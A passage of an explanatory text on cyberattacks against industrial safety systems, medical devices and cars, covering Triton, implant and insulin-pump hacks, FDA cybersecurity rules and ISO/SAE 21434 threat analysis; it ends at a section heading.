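Power companies lost that reassurance in December 2015, when intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which was possible because the equipment still had manual controls. A year later, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride disabled a large substation north of Kyiv. It could send commands to the breakers itself, whereas the 2015 intruders had operated them from the utilities' own control screens. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries,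 Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes the malware as a modular tool for equipment used throughout the electricity industry, so its makers could adapt it to other targets.

### Two shutdowns at a Saudi refinery

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, although the process seemed to be running normally. The fullest public account, a March 2019 article by E&E News, identified the refinery as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, relying on unpublished documents and mostly anonymous sources. Three years later, Jeffries and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE wrote that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

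The controller was a Triconex, made by Schneider Electric. Schneider's specialists tested it at the plant and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. According to CyberScoop, the investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not security, and attributed the shutdown to a malfunction. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, said in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* that this gave the attackers another two months in the network. On 4 August there was another shutdown, this time involving six controllers. Engineers looked further and found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then the files now known as Triton.

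The specialists' conclusion in June was natural for safety engineers, because controllers sometimes break down and nobody had yet publicly reported malware written for a safety instrumented system. A unit that shuts down a healthy process looks like a random hardware failure, and the usual response is to replace the unit and restart the process. Jeffries and colleagues now recommend training operators to consider an attack whenever they deal with such a fault.

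A badly configured firewall had let the attackers into the company's office network. They spent at least a year there before reaching the safety system, according to Jeffries and colleagues, who cite the security firm Mandiant. The attackers could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left switched to "program", the setting for loading new software.

Their code let them access the controller remotely and change its program. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* quotes a US Justice Department statement that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the refinery's safety systems from working, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure anyone nearby. Gutmanis described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

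It is less certain that the attackers had decided to cause such an accident. Disabling a safety system hurts people only if something also pushes the process outside its limits. The investigators concluded that the attackers had reached the ordinary control system too, so they may have been able to do both. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that nobody would invest so much in undermining a safety system except as a step towards something larger, such as a major accident. That inference is reasonable, but a state that only wanted the option of causing an accident in a future conflict would have made the same preparations. Sources told E&E News that the attackers apparently meant to keep their access and wait.

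### What triple redundancy did

A Triconex controller has three identical processors that vote, so a single broken one can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports that, according to the security firm FireEye, a check between the redundant processors failed in August 2017 and the controller put the process into a safe state. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while still developing the ability to do physical damage.

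So redundancy meant to handle broken hardware exposed an intruder, although one exploit should defeat three identical processors as easily as one. The check worked because the attackers had made a mistake, and it would have had nothing to detect if their code had run as intended. ICS-CERT's *HatMan*, a US government analysis of Triton under another name, warned that Triton's makers might since have fixed the bugs. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have confirmed in test environments that Triton can do what its design suggests.

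The controller also followed the usual rule of stopping the process when in doubt. The controllers shut down the refinery because of an internal inconsistency. The control room had seen nothing unusual on its screens or on the plant floor, although accounts of the attack sometimes suggest that the shutdown prevented an explosion that evening. Without the bug, there would probably have been no shutdown on 4 August, and the operators would have kept relying on a safety system that someone else could switch off.

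The intruders continued their attack after it was discovered. They deleted traces of Triton from the workstations. When the refinery began sending login codes to employees' phones, they changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists to receive the codes themselves. In October 2018 FireEye linked the attack to a state-owned research institute in Moscow, although it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton itself. Fortune (2022) reported that in March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry.

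Triton disproved the belief that a plant could count on its safety system even if attackers took over everything else. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls hearing a senior safety engineer at a very large company say that nothing effective could be done about Triton. "Of course we can (and could have)," he replied. The details of the attack support him, since it needed both a path from the office network to the safety controllers and the switches in the wrong position. Jeffries and colleagues suggest separating the networks, setting off an alarm whenever a controller enters program mode, and keeping some protection that is harder to attack through software, such as relays and mechanical pressure relief valves.

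### "Should" and "shall"

The standards for safety instrumented systems mentioned malicious action well before Triton. Ladkin's chapter reproduces the security clauses in IEC 61508 and its process-plant counterpart, IEC 61511. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Standard | What engineers are to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malicious action | Required |
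| IEC 61508 (2010) | Analyse security threats, if the hazard analysis finds malicious action reasonably foreseeable | Recommended |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Analyse vulnerabilities, if there are security threats | Recommended |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Describe in the software's safety manual any security measures taken | Required |
| IEC 61511 (2016) | Assess the security risks to the safety instrumented system | Required |
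| IEC 61511 (2016) | Design the system to be resilient against those risks | Required |
| IEC 61511 (2016) | Control access to functions such as changing the program or bypassing a sensor | Required |

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 came out a few weeks before researchers discovered Stuxnet. It allowed a company that relied on isolating its systems to decide that an attack was not reasonably foreseeable and do nothing more. If a company did expect an attack, the standard only recommended analysing it further.

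The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 dropped the condition. Every plant that follows the standard must carry out a security risk assessment covering deliberate attacks, their likelihood and consequences, and the measures taken against them. A note to the clause says this duty can fall on the plant's owner rather than the supplier, since the owner usually knows what the system connects to. Under the standard, engineers may also open a controller to changes only through a documented process with security measures. A plant that followed that rule would have had to account for every controller left in program mode. The requirement for an assessment was already a year old at the time of Triton, which gave engineers a concrete reason to take it seriously.

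Neither standard explains in detail how to secure a controller. The security standard IEC 62443 covers that. It grew out of work by ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation, and one part appeared in 2009, so the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 could refer to it. Its guidance includes how to divide a plant's network into zones so that an intruder in one cannot easily get into the others. Eric Cosman of Dow, who co-chaired ISA99, told Boyes in 2012 that adopting the committee's standard was the best way to bring security into functional safety.

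### Ladkin's objection and the committees' answer

Ladkin argues that the clauses in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are not enough. He tests them against weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, found in nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. In 1992, a contractor working remotely had loaded malware into a plant through a secure connection, and the connection's careful design helped the malware get through. Other plants had undocumented internet connections, or devices that still used the factory password. In Ladkin's view, following the two standards would not eliminate any of these weaknesses. IEC 61508 asks for analyses and documentation but no specific protective action. IEC 61511 requires control over access without saying who should have it. A plant might give access to its security guards because they patrol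 in pairs and watch each other, but a guard can't necessarily tell what a colleague is typing.

He leaves the detailed comparison to the reader, and IEC 61511 supports his point less clearly than he suggests. A competent security assessment would find a factory password, and the design clause would then require the company to deal with it. His point holds when the assessment is poor, because the standard sets no minimum list of things to check. StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that the standard also doesn't say when to repeat the assessment, although a plant's risk can change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability.

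Committee members answered that safety engineers and security engineers should each do their own work and coordinate it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes all these standards, issued guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together in *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as IEC TR 63069. Its central idea is the "security environment", defined as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers create this environment, and safety engineers then analyse hazards assuming that it works.

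This division of labour is practical because few people are experts in both fields, and security advice needs revising far more often than a standard that goes sixteen years between editions. But Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objects that the document does not call for a check that the security assessment is complete. One of its authors had said that the environment consists of all the countermeasures defined in that assessment. If the assessment overlooks a threat, the safety engineers will assume protection that does not exist, which Ladkin calls "inappropriately rash".

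Ladkin also doubts that safety and security work can be kept apart. In another message, Ladkin describes an airport terminal where an engineer who wants the vending machines always available asks for the terminal to stay open day and night, while a security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. Someone has to compare these requirements and settle the conflict. The published version of IEC TR 63069 has a section on trade-offs, but it is a technical report, so its advice is not binding.

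Companies have tried to fill the gap themselves. In *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security*, Walkington and Sugavanam (2019), who work for the control system vendor ABB, propose that plants manage safety and security through one process, with joint reviews from the first risk assessment to maintenance. This would reveal conflicts earlier, but only at companies that choose to adopt it. Without such a process, it can happen that no one takes responsibility for security. For example, an OPC Foundation specification for sending safety messages between machines calls for a threat and risk analysis of the finished system, but leaves security out of its own compliance tests because it assumes that the underlying communication layer is already secure.

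IEC is now close to replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Ladkin wrote in 2022 that the draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity, and that he had reduced his involvement because of how the committee handled it. The draft did, however, cover malicious action in the hazard analysis. A version of the scope on the British standards body BSI's consultation page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, went further and called protective measures "essential" in every relevant phase if an assessment found a foreseeable security risk. The scope listed for IEC (2026), on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, omits that sentence. Requirements on malicious action remain limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and the draft refers engineers to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069 for everything else.

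### Controllers that obey strangers

Vitek Boden's radio commands worked because the pumping stations did not check who had sent them, and many controllers still don't check. Modbus, a widely used 1979 protocol for industrial equipment, has no built-in way to verify a sender. In February 2026, CERT@VDE, a German centre that coordinates reports of industrial vulnerabilities, listed missing authentication for a critical function among the flaws in an advisory for a Festo product.

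A newer flaw affects controllers from many manufacturers because they build in the same software, CODESYS Control. Its vendor counts well over 10 million compatible devices. On 30 November 2026, CERT@VDE published the flaw, which lets anyone who can reach a controller's programming interface over a network run code on the controller without a password. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reported on 3 December that 26 products were affected. Fixes were available for 13 of them, and the vendor planned to release the rest later that month.

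One of the 26 is CODESYS Safety SIL2, software for building safety functions. The SIL in its name does not cover resistance to attack. Nobody has shown that the flaw can defeat a certified safety function in a working plant, and US officials knew of no attacks using it. The security firm Limes Security reported its findings in July and withheld the details needed for an attack. Coordinated disclosure gave the vendor more than four months, but plants had only a few days' notice before the news was public, and half the products had no fix yet.

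Attackers have continued to target energy companies. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Russia-linked group Sandworm caused another power cut in Ukraine in late 2022. In December 2025, attackers broke into about 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a heat and power plant. According to an account reposted on longform.social, they got in through internet-facing devices that still had default login details, then destroyed data and corrupted firmware, so that operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The attack did not cause a blackout. The security firm Dragos attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the group it also blames for the 2016 attack near Kyiv.

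Tools for attacking industrial equipment have also become more general. Triton was built for one controller model and its firmware, but in 2022 researchers found a set of tools, called Incontroller or Pipedream, that could scan for and interfere with several kinds of industrial device. ITPro's *Businesses warned to protect against suite of nation-state hacking tools targeting critical* reports that Mandiant saw a strong resemblance between these tools and Triton. Nobody had yet used them against a victim when they were found, which gave plants a rare chance to prepare.

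Not every reported attack is real. Forescout, a security company, put a fake water treatment plant online to observe intruders. A pro-Russian group attacked it and then boasted on Telegram that it had hit a real utility. Counts that rely on attackers' claims will therefore be too high. Victims can also miss attacks, as the Saudi refinery did when it mistook the first shutdown caused by Triton for a malfunction, so counts based on their reports may be too low.

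On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The warning covered all critical infrastructure, including hospitals and banks as well as refineries, rather than safety systems specifically. But attacking a safety system has so far taken rare skills. Even the makers of Triton, who had "unlimited resources" according to Schneider's head of cybersecurity, made a programming error that revealed the attack. AI tools that help people find and correct such errors would make the next attempt harder to detect.

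## How did medical device makers come to be required to plan for attackers?

Medical device engineers learned from accidents, not attacks, that software could kill. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had moved protection from hardware into software. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam if something was wrong. The Therac-20 also contained the software error behind the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks kept that error from injuring anyone.

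The company's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. When the Tyler clinic reported an overdose in March 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later the machine overdosed a second patient there. The clinic's physicist and the machine's operator then worked out that the operator had corrected a typing mistake in the treatment settings faster than the software could register the change. After that, they could reproduce the fault at will.

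Anyone who wanted to hurt a patient could have done the same, but the investigators had no reason to look for such a person. Leveson and Turner report that after the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold, extended its procedures to software. Those procedures dealt with programmers' mistakes. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, judged the FDA's later follow-through weak and advised engineers to design for the worst case instead of the average one. Leveson was writing about accidents, but the advice is also good for defending against attackers.

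### A defibrillator on a laboratory bench

An implantable defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio, using a computer called a programmer and a wand held within inches of the implant. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested whether someone without a programmer could adjust a Medtronic model on the market since 2003. One of them, Tadayoshi Kohno, later worked on the Chevrolet Impala attacks.

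Researchers recorded the radio traffic between a defibrillator and its programming device with an oscilloscope and a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer program. The traffic was not encrypted, so they could read the patient's name, diagnosis and heart signals. By replaying recorded commands, they changed the stored name, reset the clock and switched off the defibrillator's treatments. They could also trigger a test shock that doctors use to bring on a dangerous rhythm and check that the device will stop it. Keeping the radio link busy would drain the battery.

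The researchers attacked the defibrillator only from a few centimetres away, and it was not inside a patient. They knew of no attack on a real patient, thought the risk low, and advised people not to refuse a defibrillator because of their work. They also built prototype defences powered by the incoming radio signal instead of the implant's battery. One beeped to warn the patient that someone was communicating with the implant.

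### Insulin pumps at 300 feet

Jay Radcliffe, a diabetic, found that a stranger could send commands to the insulin pump he wore. In August 2011 he described this at the Black Hat security conference without naming the manufacturer. Three weeks later he named Medtronic because, he said, the company had not answered his calls and emails even after the Department of Homeland Security introduced him. Robertson (2011), in *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, reports that Medtronic would not discuss this and called the risk of deliberate manipulation "extremely low". The company had also said users could protect themselves by turning off the wireless function, but Radcliffe replied that they could not turn off the part he had used.

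Radcliffe told patients to keep using their pumps because his technique was, "for now", hard to carry out in practice. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), notes that an attacker needed the pump's serial number. Within months, Barnaby Jack of the security company McAfee had removed that obstacle. ABC News' *Can Your Insulin Pump Be Hacked?* (2012) reported his claim that he could make any pump within 300 feet deliver its whole 300-unit reservoir without knowing its serial number. That much insulin at once can kill. Jack demonstrated the attack on a mannequin and told CardioSource WorldNews, in *Hack Attacks* (2012), that pacemakers and defibrillators were "far behind insulin pumps" in security.

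In June 2019 the FDA advised patients to replace certain Medtronic pumps, including the models Radcliffe had warned about almost eight years earlier. Some diabetics had been buying these pumps second-hand because the flaw let them connect the pump to a glucose sensor and a small computer that adjusted their insulin automatically, before many commercial products could do so. These patients would lose a treatment they valued if the flaw was removed.

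### The scalpel argument

The demonstrations led members of Congress to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, how the FDA dealt with such risks. GAO examined the FDA's most recent relevant reviews of two devices that researchers had since hacked, a defibrillator reviewed in 2001 and an insulin pump reviewed in 2006. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) found that FDA reviewers had considered unintentional threats, such as radio interference, in four of eight areas of information security, but had not considered intentional threats in any of them.

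FDA officials explained that they concentrated on clinical risks from a device's intended use. They would review a scalpel for the harm it might do in surgery, but not for its possible use as a weapon. The comparison fits a pump less well, because a pump can check who is sending it a command, while a scalpel cannot be made to cut only for surgeons. An attacker can also target a pump from 300 feet away. By 2012 the officials accepted that the demonstrations had made intentional attacks a realistic possibility, but the auditors found that a defibrillator review from that year had not considered them.

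Adding protection can create risks for the patient. Experts told GAO that encryption could drain an implant's battery sooner, and replacing the battery requires surgery. Two security researchers disagreed, saying that newer methods used much less energy, and other experts said manufacturers had avoided these methods partly because of cost. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who represents the industry, warned against over-reacting to "hypothetical" or "fantastical" problems, in an article excerpted in Epstein Becker & Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*. Thompson's caution had some basis, since no attack on a patient was known, but it is a weaker argument against protection that adds little risk for the patient, such as ensuring that a pump accepts commands only from its own remote control.

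### Guidance, and a pump to stop using

The FDA issued draft guidance in June 2013 and a final version in October 2014. The final version, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), recommends that manufacturers submit a hazard analysis covering both intentional and unintentional security risks, a table linking each risk to the protection against it, and a plan for supplying software updates throughout the device's life. It advises against using the same password in every device, but also against controls that would keep medical staff out in an emergency. Its list of recognised standards includes parts of the industrial security standard IEC 62443.

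These were all recommendations. A manufacturer could take another approach if it still satisfied the law, which did not yet mention cybersecurity.

The FDA could still act against a particular product. In 2015 the security researcher Billy Rios and the manufacturer Hospira confirmed that someone could reach Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. On 31 July, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump (Newmarker, 2015, in *FDA*). The American Hospital Association (2015) told its members that the agency knew of no unauthorised access in a health care setting and no harm to patients. Like the Jeep recall of the same month, the FDA's warning addressed a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited. The decision was probably easier than it would have been for a new product, because Hospira had retired the Symbiq on 31 May, according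 to SecurityWeek.

In December 2016 the FDA published guidance for devices already on the market. The agency asked manufacturers to watch for new vulnerabilities, accept reports from researchers and judge whether the remaining risk to patients was acceptable. If the risk was unacceptable, manufacturers were to inform customers within 30 days and provide a fix within 60. As an incentive, the FDA would not insist on the usual formal report of a correction if the company met these deadlines, knew of no harm to patients and belonged to an information-sharing group.

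### St Jude and the short-seller

By then a dispute over pacemakers had reached the courts. MedSec, a small security firm, had examined heart devices from several manufacturers and concluded that St Jude Medical's were the least secure. It took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead of following coordinated disclosure. Muddy Waters specialised in short-selling, or betting that a company's shares will fall. MedSec's payment depended partly on how much Muddy Waters earned.

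Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016, after the health care company Abbott had agreed to buy St Jude for $25 billion. St Jude's shares fell about 5% that day. The report concerned the Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads a patient's implant by radio and sends the data to the clinic. It described two attacks through the transmitter, one that made an implant malfunction and one that drained its battery. Muddy Waters left out the technical details needed to repeat the attacks.

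St Jude called the report false and misleading. It said that an implant's radio reached only about two metres, so an attacker would have to stay near the patient for hundreds of hours to drain the battery. Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Kevin Fu, a co-author of the 2008 defibrillator study, found that the error messages the report cited as evidence of a crashed implant also appear when a healthy implant is not connected to a heart. They concluded that the report had not proved its claim, but did not conclude that St Jude's devices were secure.

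On 7 September, St Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and several people connected with them, accusing them of making false statements to profit from a fall in its shares. In October the defendants filed a report by Bishop Fox, a security firm hired for the case, whose testers said they had reproduced attacks on the implants. The court never had to decide who was right about the vulnerabilities, because the FDA was also investigating them.

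On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that someone could alter a Merlin@home transmitter and use it to send an implant commands that could drain its battery or cause wrong pacing or shocks. Abbott, which had bought the manufacturer a few days earlier, sent corrected software to the transmitters automatically. In April, the FDA wrote in a warning letter to Abbott that an outside assessment had identified security risks in 2014 and that the company had not properly included them in its risk analysis. MedSec and Muddy Waters had published some poor evidence, and they stood to gain from alarming people, but the devices did have serious vulnerabilities.

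### Three minutes in backup mode

Repairing the pacemakers themselves took longer. In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware that made a pacemaker check whether a device trying to communicate with it had permission. About 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed it. Patients had to visit a clinic, where staff loaded the firmware. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode for about three minutes, pacing at 67 beats per minute.

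Abbott told doctors how often problems had occurred in its earlier firmware updates. The last column of the table applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers.

| What could go wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number if everyone updated |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

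Fourteen failed pacemakers out of 465,000 is a small number, but no patient was known to have been attacked. An attacker would also need skill and suitable equipment, and would have to be near the patient. A doctor could therefore reasonably advise a patient whose heart depended on constant pacing to delay the update, especially if the battery was running low and the pacemaker would soon be replaced. The FDA and Abbott did not recommend removing the devices early. They advised patients to discuss the update at their next regular visit.

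Doctors had a more general reason for caution about new software. GAO reports that FDA officials told its auditors in 2012 that most software-related device problems occurred in devices whose software had changed since the agency's review. In October 2016 St Jude recalled defibrillators because a defect could make their batteries fail early, and it linked the defect to two deaths. Muddy Waters had warned two months earlier that an attacker might drain batteries, but nobody was known to have done it. In April 2018 Abbott released a firmware update that addressed both problems, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity*.

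The choice is different for someone with powerful enemies. When Dick Cheney received a new defibrillator in 2007, while he was US vice president, his cardiologist had its wireless function disabled for fear of an assassination attempt. A patient who sensibly declined in 2017 would also have needed to reconsider if someone had published a working exploit.

### Section 524B

Congress turned recommendations into legal duties in a spending law signed on 29 December 2022. The law added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a device with Bluetooth or a USB port can qualify even if its manufacturer never intended it to go online.

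A company that applies to sell such a device must now file a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure. It must also release updates on a regular cycle for known vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. Finally, it must provide a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the device, including commercial and open-source ones.

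The list addresses a problem that carmakers also have with their suppliers. A pump manufacturer may buy an operating system that contains another company's networking code, and a hospital using the pump cannot see this. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what software does. The FDA warned that many medical devices might contain Log4j and told manufacturers to check. A manufacturer with a complete and current bill of materials can search it for "Log4j" and know within minutes which products to examine. It still has to work out whether an attacker can reach the flawed code in each one.

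A search can also miss a component because suppliers may list it under different names or write its version number differently. The FDA page links to an October 2024 white paper and an April 2026 one by MITRE on making these entries consistent.

Until 1 October 2023, the FDA generally did not refuse an application solely because it lacked the new cybersecurity information, and worked with the company to complete it. From that date, it could refuse to accept an incomplete application for review. This gave security teams a strong argument in companies that might earlier have treated security as optional. However, Section 524B covers only applications made since March 2023, so it applies to a device already on sale only if the manufacturer changes the device enough to need a new application.

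On 27 September 2023, the FDA replaced its 2014 cybersecurity guidance. The FDA (2023) wrote in its official notice that threats had become "more numerous, more frequent, more severe, and more clinically impactful". The new guidance treats security as part of the quality system, the documented procedures a company uses to design and build its products. It recommends threat models, penetration tests and, separate from the safety risk assessment, a security risk assessment in which manufacturers judge how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

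Two revisions followed. The version of 27 June 2025 added a section on how to satisfy section 524B. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) replaced it on 3 February 2026. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the main reason was administrative, because the FDA had changed its quality management rules and the guidance had to match them. The guidance is still nonbinding, so a manufacturer can show that a device is secure in another way, but it can no longer leave the subject out.

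### Has anyone been hurt?

In its list of alerts from 2013 to January 2025, the FDA states that it knows of no injuries or deaths from these vulnerabilities, and of no case in which someone deliberately targeted one of the devices in clinical use. This supports the objection Thompson made more than a decade earlier. There was still no known case of someone being murdered by hacking a pacemaker, the attack journalists most often imagined.

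Doctors and regulators may not notice an attack, so the absence of reports is only limited evidence that none has happened. FDA officials told the GAO in 2012 that people reporting a device problem could choose from ten codes that might point to a security cause. By April of that year, the agency had found no such case involving an implant. But the GAO warned that the people filing reports might not recognise a security problem. Many older devices also keep no record that would distinguish a stranger's command from a patient's mistake. Even so, a large number of attacks would probably have come to light. More likely, there have been very few or none because criminals, as with cars, have easier ways to make money.

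Criminals attack hospitals with ransomware, software that makes files unreadable until the victim pays, and a hospital cannot easily work without its records. An FDA draft from 2022, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, cites the 2017 WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world. In England, hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some could not use their MRI scanners. The draft also cites a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. One of them died after a longer ambulance journey, and early reports blamed the attackers, but prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

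Better evidence comes from larger numbers of patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compared death rates among patients already in hospital when an attack began with death rates in normal weeks, and estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. This statistical estimate leaves out younger patients. At least one individual death has also been linked to ransomware. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by a 2024 attack on its laboratory provider, had contributed to a patient's death.

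These deaths show that attackers can kill patients without touching an implant or intending to kill anyone. They only partly support the case for section 524B, because ransomware usually enters through a hospital's office computers, and a more secure pacemaker would not have prevented any of these attacks. But scanners, monitors and laboratory machines often run ordinary operating systems on the same network. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before WannaCry used it, but hospitals often could not install such fixes on a medical device until its manufacturer had approved them. A legal duty to supply updates promptly helps reduce that delay. If the aim is to save the most lives, scanners, monitors and laboratory machines probably deserve more attention than pacemakers.

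### Devices in 2025 and 2026

The latest alert on the FDA's list, from 30 January 2025, concerns such a machine, the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure and is also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that it sent patient data to a fixed internet address outside the hospital and could accept files from there that overwrote its software. CISA described this as a backdoor, a hidden way in. The security firm Claroty thought careless design more likely, since the manual told users to set up a server at that address. Hospitals faced a risk in either case, because whoever controlled the address could use the connection. The FDA advised hospitals to disable the monitor's network functions, or to stop using it if they relied on remote monitoring.

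Some newer devices are harder to attack than those of 2011. In September 2022 the FDA warned that an intruder could make a Medtronic MiniMed 600 series pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but only if the intruder was nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another component, such as a glucose sensor. Barnaby Jack had been able to attack a pump at any time from across a car park. The two cases involve different pumps and flaws, so they do not measure the industry's progress.

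Older equipment is the larger problem. Hospitals keep expensive machines for ten years or more, often after the manufacturer has stopped supporting their software, and software updates can't always fix them. When Fresenius Kabi corrected flaws in an infusion system in 2021, it found that about 1,200 pumps needed new hardware. The FDA has published advice from MITRE on managing such devices, which includes planning to replace them and agreeing who is responsible for them until then. A hospital that can't afford to replace a working monitor may have to disconnect it from the network and send a nurse to read it.

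## How do engineers analyse a hazard that someone may cause on purpose?

Carmakers now analyse the same product twice, with a hazard analysis for safety and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for security. In both, engineers start from the harm, rate it and end with design requirements. The two analyses differ in how engineers judge whether the harm will happen.

### Exposure, when someone picks the moment

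*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the scales for the three ratings in a car hazard analysis. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability, the average driver's ability to avoid the harm, goes up to C3. Engineers can look up many exposure values in standard tables, such as those from the German car industry association.

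Suppose a fault could cause a death that no driver could prevent. If the fault is dangerous in everyday driving (E4), the function needs automotive safety integrity level D, the strictest. Each step down in exposure lowers the level by one, so level B is enough if the fault is dangerous only in situations that take up less than 1% of driving time (E2).

That reduction is unjustified if an attacker waits for the rare situation. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested such attacks in a simulator on OpenPilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes for a driver who has to stay alert. They assumed that the attacker already had malicious code in the car. The code read the car's messages about its speed, its lane and the vehicle ahead, and altered commands only when the situation was dangerous.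 These attacks led to a hazard in 83.4% of cases, and the driver got no warning in 99.7% of those. The simulated car sometimes left its lane even without an attack, so the attacks may not account for every hazard. The attacker also aimed to cause the hazard before a driver could respond, within about 2.5 seconds on average, which undermined the controllability rating as well.

If engineers rated exposure as E4 wherever an attack is possible, almost every function that could kill would need level D, and the analysis would still not account for how hard the attack is. Level D does not prevent attacks either. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites research in which attackers injected faults to disturb level D microcontrollers, whose paired processors check each other's work.

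### From damage scenario to risk value

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard, rate attack feasibility instead of exposure. In an invented example, a robot carries racks of goods around a warehouse, and technicians set it up from a phone over Bluetooth. They can change its top speed and the size of the zone in which it brakes when its laser scanner detects a person. The robot does not check who is connecting.

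The team starts with a damage scenario, which ISO/SAE (2021) defines as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. A robot maker would have to replace "road user" with anyone near the robot. In this example, the robot runs into a worker who expects it to stop. The team rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety impact is severe because the worker could die.

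The team next describes the threat scenario, which is what an attacker would have to compromise to cause the damage. In this case, it is the integrity of the braking-zone setting. Forged messages from the laser scanner could cause the same collision, so they would be a separate threat scenario. The team then works out an attack path, the series of deliberate actions that would carry out the threat. Here, the attacker parks outside the warehouse, connects to the robot, shrinks the braking zone to a few centimetres and drives away. The collision happens later, when a worker steps in front of the robot.

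The team rates the feasibility of this path as very low, low, medium or high, and combines it with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, as feasibility rises from very low to high, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 for a severe impact and from 1 to 4 for a major one. The team can then avoid the risk by removing the wireless channel, reduce it by adding authentication, share it through insurance or a contract, or retain it and write down why.

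### What a published exploit does to the score

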